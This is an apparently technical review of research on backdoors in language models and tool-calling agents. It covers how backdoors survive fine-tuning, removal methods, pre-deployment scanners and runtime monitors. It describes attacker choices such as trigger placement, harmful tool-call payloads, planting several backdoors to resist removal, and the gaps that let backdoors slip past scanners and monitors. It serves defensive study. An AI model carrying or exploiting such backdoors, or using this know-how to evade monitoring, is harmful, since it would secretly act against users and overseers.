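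New data may weaken a backdoor more than further training on the same data. When Zhan and colleagues trained the 7B model for twice as long on the same sessions, attack success only fell from 20% to 17%. When they continued training from near that point, more of the same data left attack success at 16%, while new sessions lowered it to 2%. The model had gone through the original data almost five times by the end of the first fine-tuning, so it probably made few errors on those sessions, and training on them again produced small gradients and changed little. However, the new sessions were all failed attempts at the tasks, and training on them also ran for longer, so novelty may not be the only reason for the difference. Training on failures could also make an agent worse at its job.

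The same fine-tuning method can give very different results depending on the data. In the earlier version of their experiment, Zhan and colleagues divided the sessions differently and allowed some overlap between the attacker's and the developer's data. After fine-tuning, the attack succeeded 40% of the time in the 7B model and 49% in the 3B model, compared with 20% and 8% in the later version. Only two complete sessions appeared in both sets, though the sets may also have shared tasks through different sessions. The result for the 3B model differed sixfold between the two versions, so one study's figure is weak evidence of what another developer should expect.

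The trigger and the way the attacker plants it also make a difference. Cui and colleagues compared backdoors trained on rare words with backdoors made by BadEdit, which edits the weights directly. Their payload was a refusal to answer. Each cell gives the attack success rate before and after fine-tuning on clean film reviews:

| Model | Trained on rare words | Edited weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% → 70% | 69% → 48% |
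| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% → 0% | 53% → 54% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 87% → 4% | 49% → 53% |

The edited backdoors worked only 49% to 69% of the time at first, but fine-tuning didn't weaken them in the two larger models. These are small models that sort reviews, so the figures may not apply to agents. For agents, the trigger's position matters too. After fine-tuning, Zhan and colleagues' 7B model produced the payload in 20% of tests when the trigger was at a random place in the session, but in only 2% when the same trigger was at the earliest possible place.

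Some of the disagreement may come from how the researchers count successful attacks. Boisvert and colleagues let the agent run a whole task and count an attack as successful if the payload appears anywhere. Zhan and colleagues judge each attack on a single continuation. If an agent encountered the trigger on ten pages during a task and had an independent 20% chance of responding each time, it would produce the payload in 89% of tasks. The two studies could therefore report very different figures for equally persistent backdoors.

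Model size is a weaker explanation. In *Sleeper Agents*, backdoors lasted longer in larger models, but Zhan and colleagues' largest model kept slightly less of its backdoor than their smallest.

Developers trying to preserve a model's old skills may unknowingly preserve a backdoor too. A common way to prevent forgetting is to mix examples of an earlier task into later training. Cui and colleagues planted a backdoor in a model that sorts film reviews, then fine-tuned it on maths and code. When they left out the reviews, accuracy on reviews fell to 81% and attack success to 67%. When they mixed in some clean reviews, accuracy was 88% and the attack worked every time. This backdoor was designed to survive further training, so the clean reviews might not preserve an ordinary one as well.

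### What a small remainder is worth to an attacker

A developer might be satisfied if training reduces a backdoor from 100% to 2%. But the attacker may need only one success, and at 2% the chance of at least one in 100 independent exposures to the trigger is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

This holds only if the exposures differ. Zhan and colleagues made their models always choose the most likely next token, so repeating an identical session would give the same result. An attacker could get a hundred different exposures by putting the trigger in a software package that a hundred projects use. With only one target and one file, the risk would be closer to 2%.

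The 2% estimate is uncertain because it comes from two successes in 100 tests. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%, which puts the chance of at least one success over 100 exposures between 22% and nearly 100%. Even a developer who knew the trigger would need about 3,000 different tests with no successes to be reasonably confident that the rate was below 0.1%.

### Planting a known backdoor to remove an unknown one

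A developer who knows a backdoor's trigger can train the model to behave normally when the trigger appears, which is called unlearning. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can try planting a second backdoor with a known trigger and then unlearning that one. If the two backdoors share parts of the model, removing the second may also damage the first.

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, looked for such shared parts. They measured how a trigger t changes the model's activations h at a given layer, averaged over many prompts x:

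average of h(x with t) − h(x)

In pairs of backdoors that made a model answer harmful requests, both backdoors changed the activations in the middle and later layers in similar directions. The cosine similarity was 0.8 to 1 for triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types. Some similarity is expected when two triggers lead to similar answers, so these figures alone don't prove a common mechanism.

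Removing the second backdoor nevertheless worked well. The table shows how often a Llama model with 8 billion parameters answered harmful requests when the unknown trigger was present. CROW and BEEAR are earlier removal methods.

| Treatment | Random string as trigger | Literary style as trigger | Sentence structure as trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 58% | 88% | 24% |
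| Pruning half the adapter's weights | 75% | 92% | 71% |
| 4-bit quantization | 83% | 88% | 69% |
| CROW | 76% | 91% | 77% |
| BEEAR | 8% | 59% | 16% |
| Planting and removing a known backdoor | 1% | 7% | 2% |

BEEAR also ruined the model's ordinary answers in the first case, while the new method left their quality about the same. In Qwen and Mistral models, the new method cut attack success to 3% or less, though Mistral's answers got somewhat worse.

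The method may have worked on the random string partly because the backdoored model already responded to the known trigger, a rare word, in a third of tests before it was trained to do so. Teaching the model to ignore that word would then partly correct the original backdoor directly. In the other two cases, the model hardly responded to the word beforehand, and the method still worked.

However, the defender has to know what the attacker wants the model to do. Using a known backdoor that made the model insult the user did not reliably remove one that made it answer harmful requests. This is a serious limitation for agents, because an attacker can choose any action the agent's tools allow.

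In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied which backdoors are removed together. They put eight backdoors into each of six models of up to 8 billion parameters, then unlearned one backdoor at a time. The backdoors switched the output to French or German, made it positive or negative, changed it to upper or lower case, or made it state one of two names in a fixed sentence.

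In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, unlearning the German backdoor or either of the two backdoors that change letters also removed the French one. Training for just as long on clean text had no effect on any backdoor, so the unlearning itself was responsible. But the model still produced the fixed sentences almost every time after the researchers had unlearned other kinds of backdoors.

This result is discouraging because an agent backdoor that issues one exact command looks more like a fixed sentence than a change of language. The successes may also be somewhat misleading, because all eight triggers consisted of three unusual words, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the model may partly have learned to ignore triggers of that form.

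### Removing backdoors from agents

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried the method on tool-calling agents, using Qwen3-8B and simulated tasks in daily life, office work and banking. The triggers were facts such as the user's city, network address or language, and the payloads included deleting files, changing a password and transferring money. Unlike Iwahana and colleagues' defender, theirs knew neither the trigger nor the payload, and planted a second backdoor with a different trigger and payload.

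In 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor alone erased the first in about 56% of cases. The original still worked in 15% and partly worked in 10%. In the remaining 19%, the attacker's trigger set off the defender's payload, which Huang and colleagues call rerouting. Their second backdoors also had harmful payloads, so a developer who stopped after planting the second backdoor could have an agent with two ways to do harm.

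They then unlearned the second backdoor in 40 of the models. In one version, they trained the model to carry on with the user's task when it saw the known trigger. This left the original backdoor's success rate below 5% in 21 of 22 models and lowered ordinary task success by about four percentage points. In the other version, the model had to point out the trigger, refuse the harmful action and then continue. That worked in 14 of 18 models. The first version looks better, although the numbers are small.

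The method worked for exact tool calls, which is encouraging because Bouger and colleagues' results with fixed sentences gave reason to doubt that it would. But Huang and colleagues made all their backdoors in much the same way. In every poisoned example, the model announced that it had detected a trigger before it acted. The unlearning may work by removing this shared behavior, which a real attacker's backdoor might not have. The original backdoor never persisted when the two triggers were of the same type and so shared the same announcement.

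Huang and colleagues call a backdoor "erased" if its success rate is 5% or lower, so an "erased" backdoor can still work. At a 4% success rate, a hundred independent exposures would have a 98% chance of producing at least one success.

Some models kept a trace of the backdoor even when they no longer acted on it. Models trained to refuse still announced the trigger every time, as expected. Another model behaved normally again, but when Huang and colleagues examined its internal layers with the original trigger present, words related to the trigger were still among the ten most favoured in some layers. This is harmless by itself, but the model may be easier to corrupt than a clean one.

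An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors at once. When a model had two to four, planting another to remove them erased only 36%. Unlearning the new one then brought the success rate below 5% in 19 of 21 tested cases. Even when the researchers knew one of the original triggers and unlearned that backdoor, 8 of 60 others still had success rates above 5%.

### Pruning the neurons responsible

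Instead of retraining the model, a defender can try to find and switch off the neurons that carry the backdoor, but this depends on finding the right ones. In their comparison, Iwahana and colleagues tested a crude version of this approach. They deleted the smallest half of an adapter's weights, which barely affected the attack.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents a more selective method. It reports that backdoored models also respond to words other than the trigger, and that the model's internal representation of a harmful request with the trigger is much like that of a harmless request. The method therefore searches for words that have this effect on harmful requests, then prunes the neurons the effect depends on. In six open models, pruning 0.1% of the neurons cut attack success by more than 95% and kept about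 97% of normal performance. The 95% is relative, so a backdoor that worked 70% of the time could still work up to 3.5% of the time.

The search works because the defender knows what a harmful request looks like and how the model should respond to it. But a backdoored agent can receive an ordinary request, such as fixing a test, and add a tool call that is harmful only because nobody asked for it. The defender would need another way to recognise this payload before looking for the neurons that produce it.

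Pruning might work better against the Lazarus attack, which hides a tool call in a few neurons that ordinary text rarely activates. A developer could switch off such neurons in the last block without knowing the trigger, with little effect on normal performance. An attacker who expected this could use neurons that ordinary text activates more often, but would then risk harming the model's normal performance.

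## Scanning a model before it is used

Removing a backdoor takes time and can make a model worse, so developers first want to know whether the model has one. They have a checkpoint but don't know the trigger or the payload, and often have no clean version of the model for comparison.

Trying every possible trigger is impractical if the trigger can be any string. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, triggers of five tokens, and trying a million per second would take about ten billion years. Knowing that a model has a backdoor doesn't make the trigger much easier to find. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon describes a puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street, which had apparently used 20,000 hours of GPU time to put backdoors into three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. Contestants got the full weights and could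 query the models and read their activations. zxsimon and a friend first had an automated assistant send the models all kinds of prompts, with little success.

Defenders may fail to find a backdoor's trigger even when they know its payload. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender knows what the backdoor does and that the trigger is a meaningful circumstance, such as a certain year, rather than an arbitrary string. Their methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

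Scanners therefore look for side effects of planting a backdoor. They differ in what the defender has to supply:

| Method | What the defender needs | Runs the suspect model? | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing out memorised training data | The model's files | Yes | Likely triggers and a verdict |
| Reading the weights | The files, the base model and at least six clean fine-tuned versions of it | No | One token of the trigger |
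| Matching a reference model | The files, a related clean model and a wide range of prompts | Yes | A ranking of prompts |
| Self-feeding | Text access and a way to recognise the payload | Yes | Suspicious outputs |

### Drawing out the poisoned examples

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner from Microsoft that needs only the model's files. It relies on language models' tendency to memorise some of their training data. Backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well, perhaps because those examples all repeat the same trigger and payload.

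The first step is to make the model reproduce these examples. When the input ends with the chat template's marker for the start of a user's message, the model writes the message itself, and the result often resembles its fine-tuning data. The scanner does this 510 times with different sampling settings. For models with a fixed payload, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the base model.

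The second step looks for recurring fragments with a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA. The scanner removes duplicates and standard text, then groups outputs that share many short character sequences. It keeps sequences found in at least a third of a group, joins overlapping ones and continues with the fragments from the largest group.

These fragments may contain the trigger, but they also contain a lot of ordinary text. In the third step, the scanner cuts them into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts p, and computes

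L(x) = average over p of [γ L_attn(x, p) + δ L_ent(x, p) + ζ L_div(x, p)]

where γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts. A low total is suspicious.

L_attn is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's, where attention is the weight a model gives to earlier tokens when it processes a later one. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another and receive little attention from the prompt's tokens, so L_attn is low for a trigger.

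L_ent is mainly the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions. Entropy is 0 if the next token is certain and log 4, or about 1.39, if four tokens are equally likely. A trigger with a fixed payload makes the output almost certain, so the entropy is close to 0. The scanner adds penalties for candidate triggers that only make the model stop or repeat a single token.

L_div compares the output with the model's usual answer. If b₁ to b_S are the tokens the model writes in response to p alone, and p_t(b_t) is the probability it gives to b_t when the candidate is also present, then

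L_div = (1 / (S log V)) Σ log p_t(b_t)

where V is the size of the vocabulary. This is very negative if the candidate makes the usual answer improbable.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest totals on 24 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?" A backdoored model with a fixed payload gives the same answer to every question, whereas a clean model's answers should differ. The scanner flags the model if any candidate changes the similarity between the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

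The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because backdoors often respond to parts of it. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random selections of tokens from a five-token trigger, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time in a Gemma model with 270 million parameters. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model responded at high rates to three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini was less tolerant of partial triggers. Li and colleagues found that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference in the backdoored models they tested, although it made a large difference in Zhan and colleagues' coding agents. This tolerance gives the scanner more ways to succeed, though it isn't part of the score. In a few models, the scanner found a phrase that barely resembled the real trigger but set off the backdoor every time.

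### What the scanner found and missed

The main test used 41 backdoored models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters, which repeat a hostile sentence when the trigger appears in their input. The scanner found 36 of them, or 87.8%, and flagged none of 13 clean models. In three of the five failures, it ranked pieces of the payload above the trigger, and in the other two the trigger was missing from the list of fragments.

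All 41 models have the same trigger and payload, and differ only in the base model (one of seven), the fine-tuning method and the random seed. Half of the training examples contained the trigger, which made it easy for the models to memorise. The result is good evidence that the scanner works on this backdoor in many models, but weak evidence that it works on other backdoors.

A second test used six models that write insecure code when the prompt gives a certain year. The scanner flagged five, one of them because of a code fragment unrelated to the year. Bullwinkel and colleagues reweighted the three parts of the score for this test and replaced the final check with a program that looks for vulnerabilities. They flagged a model if a candidate at least doubled the frequency of vulnerabilities. They say that the scanner needs no knowledge of the payload, which is true of the search for candidates,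 but someone still has to decide which kind of change in behaviour the final check looks for. They checked the 13 clean models only for repetitive answers, so the false-alarm rate of the check for insecure code is unknown.

The scanner also assumes that the backdoor came from fine-tuning on poisoned examples. If an attacker calculated the weights directly, there may be no examples to recover. Microsoft says that the scanner may miss triggers that identify who owns a model, and that the company has not yet explored models that process images. It recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

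### Reading a trigger from the weights

A backdoored model has to recognise its trigger, so the weights that process the trigger's tokens must have changed. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for this change without running the suspect model at all. The method subtracts the weights of a clean fine-tuned model from those of the suspect, which gives a difference ΔW for each matrix. It then asks how strongly ΔW responds to each token in the vocabulary:

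σ(k) = average over matrices of ‖ΔW x(k)‖

Here x(k) is the input that token k normally produces at that layer, measured on the trusted base model. The method uses only the matrices applied directly to a layer's input, because they determine which inputs the layer responds to.

On its own, σ is almost useless. Fine-tuning tends to strengthen the same directions whatever the task, and the σ values of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own normal range:

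z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

where μ(k) and s(k) are the token's mean and standard deviation across pairs of clean fine-tuned models. Suppose one token has σ = 0.5, and clean models give it 0.45 on average with a standard deviation of 0.05. Its z is 1. Another token has σ = 0.1, but clean models give it 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.01, so its z is 8. The second token is much more suspicious, though its raw value is lower. The method takes each token's highest z across the early layers and returns the top token that consists of at least three letters.

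The test models answered questions about capital cities, but agreed with the user's wrong suggestion when a two-word trigger phrase was present. Their training data also contained harmless phrases that shared a word with the trigger, so the method couldn't succeed just by detecting that some phrase at the start of a prompt was special. Khilar fixed the procedure before creating the final test triggers. The method's single answer was a token of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight built on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. It was also right in all six Qwen2.5-0.5B models, but Khilar doesn't count these because they had learned the underlying task poorly.

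This result is striking because the method picks one token out of about 50,000 and, unlike some adapter detectors, needs no examples of poisoned models. But it can't return a trigger made only of digits, which could be a problem if the trigger is a date. The tests also used the same task and payload throughout, and only tiny models, with at most half a billion parameters. Khilar cites a different weights-only detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. AUC is the chance that a random poisoned model scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing would give 0.5.

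The method can also wrongly flag clean models. When it was used to detect backdoors rather than name triggers, it at first flagged two of six clean models because they had been trained at an unusual learning rate. Rescaling the weight differences removed these false alarms. The trace in the weights is also not the backdoor itself. Resetting every scanned weight to its original value left the attack success rate at 97%, and the scan still ranked the trigger first in a model that had lost its backdoor.

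The main benefit of this approach is that the defender doesn't need to find a prompt that triggers the backdoor. Khilar also lists not having to run an untrusted model as an advantage, but this matters little to most developers, because a model's output does nothing until a harness executes it.

### Comparing the suspect with a reference model

Both of these methods look for particular tokens, which is a poor fit for a trigger that is a topic or a situation. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare the suspect with a clean public model instead. The two models normally differ in many harmless ways, so the researchers first train the clean one to imitate the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The training minimises

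average over prompts x of Σ_l ‖h_l^ref(x) − h_l^sus(x)‖²

where h_l^ref and h_l^sus are the activations of the reference and the suspect at layer l, usually at the last token of the prompt.

The ordinary prompts don't contain the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. The defender then gives both models a much wider range of prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the two models' activations still differ. Prompts that are only close to the trigger also rank high, which is useful because the prompts are unlikely to include the trigger itself.

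In one test model, based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the trigger is an obsessive love of Harry Potter and the payload is a quotation from the villain. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts on two measures. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter don't set off the backdoor, but the group containing them ranked first on one measure and scored 6 standard deviations above the average group on the other.

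One study tested 12 suspect models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, eight of them with backdoors. It scored each ranking of groups, with 1 meaning that all the relevant groups were at the top. Rankings for the backdoored models scored 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for random order. The method also worked on a model made to do badly on multiple-choice questions. It gave only a weak signal for political censorship in a DeepSeek model, where no relevant group made the top ten.

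These results probably overstate somewhat how well the method works. A language model wrote most of the prompts without knowing about any backdoor, but the researchers added a few groups of prompts close to the triggers by hand. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts. That is plausible for a trigger about Harry Potter, but less so for one about a single company's internal software.

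The method ranks groups by score but doesn't determine whether a model has a backdoor, and even a model without one has a top ten. The scores roughly follow a bell curve. Among 518 independent values from a bell curve, there is about an even chance that at least one lies 3 or more standard deviations above the average. A score of 3 is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor by itself, although a score of 6 is remarkable. One backdoor slanted the model's answers to policy questions when the user claimed to work for the US government. Three groups that Haselhorst and colleagues highlight for this backdoor scored between 2.8 and 3.1, so a defender who didn't know what to look for might well have ignored them.

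This method works poorly when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no prompts are related to it. In two models that comply with harmful requests when the prompt ends in a memorised string, the top groups pointed to unusual handling of harmful requests but did not reveal the string. Some of that difference may not come from tampering, since two independently trained chat models refuse differently. The results also depend on the reference model. With a Llama reference for suspect Qwen models, the ranking scores fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, compared with 0.28 for a random order.

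Haselhorst and colleagues also tested the premise of Microsoft's scanner on the Harry Potter model. They drew 512 short samples from the model without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. That sample, a question about the title of the fourth book, would not have triggered the backdoor. Their own method ranked it second among the samples, so the two approaches might work well together.

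The test suggests that memorisation helps less when the trigger is a topic, since the poisoned examples don't share a phrase the model could repeat. But it is not a fair test of the whole scanner. Only about 5% of this model's training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's models, and that alone might explain much of the difference. The researchers also used one sampling setting instead of 510.

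A quicker comparison with a clean model measures how easily the suspect would pick up a second backdoor. Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, make up a trigger and payload and compute each model's loss on them before any training. They flag the suspect if

L_clean − L_suspect > τ

for some threshold τ, on the theory that a backdoored model already has a pathway from strange inputs to malicious outputs. An earlier scanner, ICLScan, rests on a similar idea, but puts examples of the made-up backdoor in the prompt. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried it, it found only 4 of their 12 Phi-4-mini models and 5 of their 12 Llama models, and it had to know the payload to find any.

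### Feeding a model its own output

Of the methods described so far, only ICLScan works for a developer who can do no more than send text to a model and read the replies, and it requires knowing the payload. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) proposes another method that works with this limited access, called self-feeding. The tester sends an ordinary message, such as a request for a joke, then sends the model's reply back as the next message, repeating this for up to ten steps. The text tends to drift towards the model's fine-tuning data and may eventually include a trigger.

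Researchers put backdoors into six models of 3 to 15 billion parameters and started 20 chains on each. The chains exposed five of the six models, although only 23 of the 120 chains succeeded. By comparison, sending the same message ten times worked for one of 120 combinations of model and message. Two chains on the clean versions of the models raised false alarms. Stopping each chain after four steps would have avoided both and still exposed the same five models.

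If every chain had an independent 19% chance of success, 20 chains would expose a model with a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.19)²⁰ ≈ 99%

This is too optimistic, because none of the sixth model's chains succeeded. The chance of success evidently depends on the model, and running more chains may not help with a model that never drifts towards its trigger.

The test was also very easy. Backdoor examples made up 80% of the training data, and nearly nine-tenths of them concerned stealing credentials. One of the 20 supposedly unrelated opening messages asked for help with lost credentials. The scanner recognised success by looking for the known malicious strings, which a real defender wouldn't have. Self-feeding takes little enough compute to try on any model, but finding nothing is weak evidence against a more carefully planted backdoor.

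### How often an alarm would be right

Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but 13 is a small number. If the true false-alarm rate were 21%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none:

(1 − 0.21)¹³ ≈ 0.05

The test is therefore consistent with any rate from zero to about 21%. One clean model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

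The false-alarm rate matters so much because most public models are presumably clean. Suppose a hub scans 100,000 models, of which 100 have a backdoor, and the scanner finds 87.8% of these:

| False-alarm rate | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 88 | 100 | 47% |
| 1% | 88 | 999 | 8% |
| 5% | 88 | 4,995 | 1.7% |
| 21% | 88 | 20,979 | 0.4% |

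Nobody knows whether one backdoored model in 1,000 is a realistic rate. If backdoors are rarer, the figures in the last column get worse. If a company has other reasons to suspect a model and puts the chance of a backdoor at 10%, it could trust an alarm much more. With a 1% false-alarm rate, about 91% of such alarms would be correct.

False alarms are less of a burden if someone can check them quickly. Microsoft's scanner reports the phrase that changed the model's behaviour, so a reviewer can test it. A reviewer would probably dismiss the phrase about biology quickly. Khilar's method gives a single token, which a reviewer can also test, though they may have to guess the rest of the trigger. If a detector only labels a model as suspicious, the reviewer still has to work out whether it has a backdoor.

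Researchers could fairly easily get a better estimate of the false-alarm rate. Scanning about 300 clean models without a false alarm would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. The detection rate is harder to establish because it depends on which backdoors attackers use, and the 87.8% detection rate applies to one trigger and one payload. If the scanner can't detect a certain kind of backdoor at all, passing the scan is no evidence that a model lacks it.

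### Backdoors that are provably undetectable

Attackers who know how a scanner works can often make it less effective. In some tests they did this without weakening the backdoor, while in others they could do so only by damaging the backdoor. Theoretical work shows that, for some models, even the best scanner cannot always detect a backdoor.

One proof in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022) concerns a defender who can query a model but can't see its weights. The attacker adds a check to the model for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can verify. If the input contains a valid signature, the model gives the attacker's chosen output, and otherwise it behaves as before. For the defender, finding an input that sets off the backdoor would mean forging a signature, which cryptographers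 believe is infeasible. The check can be added to almost any model, but someone who reads the weights might notice it.

The other proof covers defenders who have the weights, but only for simple two-layer networks in which the first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker picks numbers that look random but have a hidden structure. Khilar notes that the proof depends on two problems, continuous learning with errors and sparse principal component analysis, being hard to solve. If these problems are as hard as researchers believe, no efficient method can tell the attacker's numbers from ordinary random ones.

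A language model is different because training changes nearly all of its weights. According to Khilar, later work has extended such results to pretrained image models and to a class of deep feedforward networks. In those feedforward networks, even a defender with unlimited computing power couldn't detect the backdoor. None of these proofs is about language models that act as agents.

They also assume that the attacker constructs the weights. Most of the backdoors that researchers have put into agents came from training on poisoned examples, and Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that these are easier to find. Training can only install a rule for recognising the trigger if the rule is learnable from examples, and someone with the weights can in principle reconstruct a learnable rule. Poisoned data can't install a signature check, because it isn't learnable from examples. The argument doesn't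 cover attackers who edit weights directly, as in Lazarus, though nobody has shown that Lazarus is undetectable.

The theorems rule out a scanner that finds every possible backdoor in every kind of model, but they don't show that the backdoors attackers can currently put into language models are undetectable. The experiments above found many of them.

### Scanning models that call tools

None of the scanner tests described above involved tool calls, but some of the signals might carry over to agents. A backdoor that makes an agent issue one exact command has a fixed output, the kind Microsoft's scanner handles best, and that command should lower the entropy of the output much as a fixed sentence does.

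Recovering the trigger would probably be harder. Microsoft's scanner has the model generate text from the start of a user's message, where the trigger appeared in the test models. In Kerkoporta's training data, the trigger is inside a tool result, after an ordinary request and at least one tool call, so the model would have to reproduce a long stretch of the session from memory to reach it. Starting generation at the marker that opens a tool result might help, but Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't test this.

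A scanner could also use the right trigger and still miss the backdoor. The 24 questions about capitals and boiling points are asked without any tools available, and one version of Kerkoporta never produced its payload unless it had access to a particular tool. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* lists other conditions that a chat test would miss, such as a certain set of permissions or a state that builds up over several turns. It concludes that testing a model in a chat window can't certify how it will behave in a different harness.

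Activation matching may be easier to adapt to agents. A developer who already runs agents has plenty of ordinary sessions for training the reference model, and could compare the two models' activations just before each tool call. Collecting sessions close enough to an unknown trigger would be difficult.

A developer could adapt Microsoft's scanner to check tool calls by inserting each candidate trigger into a recorded session, with simulated versions of the usual tools, and comparing the model's next tool call with and without it. The scanner would need a new final check, because the existing ones look for repetitive answers and insecure code. Many candidates would change the next call for harmless reasons, so the new check would have to look for calls unrelated to the user's request.

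## Catching a triggered backdoor while the agent runs

A scanner has to find a backdoor without knowing the trigger, but while the agent runs, the attacker supplies the trigger and the model reacts to it. The defender can then check the model's activations, which may differ from those in normal work, and its proposed action, which may be unrelated to the user's task. These checks have to finish before the harness executes the action, because some actions, such as uploads, can't be undone. Monitoring activations also requires control of the software that runs the model. Developers have that control when they run an open-weight model on their own servers, but usually not when they use a hosted model.

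### Linear probes

A linear probe multiplies each activation at one layer by a fixed number, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. If h is the list of activations and w the list of multipliers, the probe raises an alarm when

w · h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … > τ

The usual way to find w is to train on examples of the behaviour, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger has no such examples. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic showed that two short texts could be enough. In both, someone asks the model whether it is a helpful AI. The answer is "no" in one and "yes" in the other, and w is the difference between the two texts' activations at the last token. The researchers tested this probe on a model from *Sleeper Agents* that writes exploitable code when the prompt gives a certain year. It separated prompts that trigger this behaviour from other prompts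 with an AUC of 99.3% (guessing would give 50%). The probe needs only the prompt, so it can raise the alarm before the model writes anything.

Similar probes worked on the other sleeper-agent models and, as expected, found no difference on a model without a backdoor. But the signal was suspiciously easy to find. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUC of 95.3%. In the middle layers, the model's activations on coding prompts differed mainly by whether it was about to write exploitable code. Anthropic's researchers thought their way of inserting the backdoor might have made the signal so prominent.

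A later test partly supports that worry. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) tried probes made from contrasting sentences on a model with a backdoor planted through reinforcement learning from human feedback. The probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but did not cleanly separate requests with the trigger from those without it. This suggests that no generic pair of sentences will work for every backdoor, although the test did not repeat Anthropic's, because its sentences were about cheerful or ugly words.

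A detector with a high AUC can still raise too many false alarms in an agent, where they add up over many steps. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a detector with a target false-alarm rate of 10% on clean examples. At that rate, if false alarms were independent across steps, over 99% of harmless 50-step jobs would set off at least one.

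### Detecting unusual processing

Anomaly detectors learn what normal processing looks like and flag departures from it. Most measure how far a model's activations are from its activations on trusted examples. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) instead tests whether a new output depends on the same weights as the outputs on trusted examples do.

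They make many copies of the model, each with slightly different weights. For each copy they measure the loss on the trusted examples and the loss on the answer that the original model gave to the new input. If both depend on the same weights, the two losses should rise and fall together. For an input x with answer ŷ, the score is

S(x) = average over trusted examples z of corr[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)]

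where ℓ is the loss and the correlation is across the altered copies w. A low score is suspicious. The reasoning is that a backdoor which leaves normal performance intact must rely mainly on weights that normal performance hardly depends on.

The researchers tested three backdoors in a small Gemma model, all of which make it reply with a fixed hostile sentence. The simple trigger is a marker in the prompt. The contextual trigger is a biography from which the model has to infer that the user is a software engineer. The obfuscated backdoor comes from training designed to hide it from activation-based detectors. The table gives the AUC, and the first three methods all use activations:

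| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | TED | Autoencoder | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.943 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Contextual | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
| Obfuscated | 0.660 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

The result for the contextual backdoor is the most relevant to agents, because a topic or situation can trigger a backdoor in an agent. However, all three backdoors may have been easier to detect because no trusted example contains anything like the odd reply they produce. A malicious tool call has the same form as a legitimate one, so its losses might correlate better with those of the trusted examples.

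The method is also slow, because it needs many runs of the model and gradient calculations. Keenan and colleagues suggest checking everything with an activation monitor that needs little compute and using their method only on what it flags. That would help little with the contextual backdoor, where two of the three activation methods did about as well as guessing. A monitor using either of those would have to flag nearly everything to avoid missing attacks. The defender also needs trusted examples, although detection got only gradually worse when up to 5% of them contained the trigger.

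### Watching what fine-tuning changed

Zhong and Raghunathan use the weights to decide which activations to watch. They subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and split the difference into directions, ordered by strength:

ΔW = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

The method takes the 20 directions uᵢ with the largest σᵢ from each of two matrices in every layer. It then runs the model on ordinary text and records the highest and lowest similarity between the model's activations and each direction. Later inputs whose similarities fall outside these ranges raise an alarm. The method requires the base model but no examples of the trigger.

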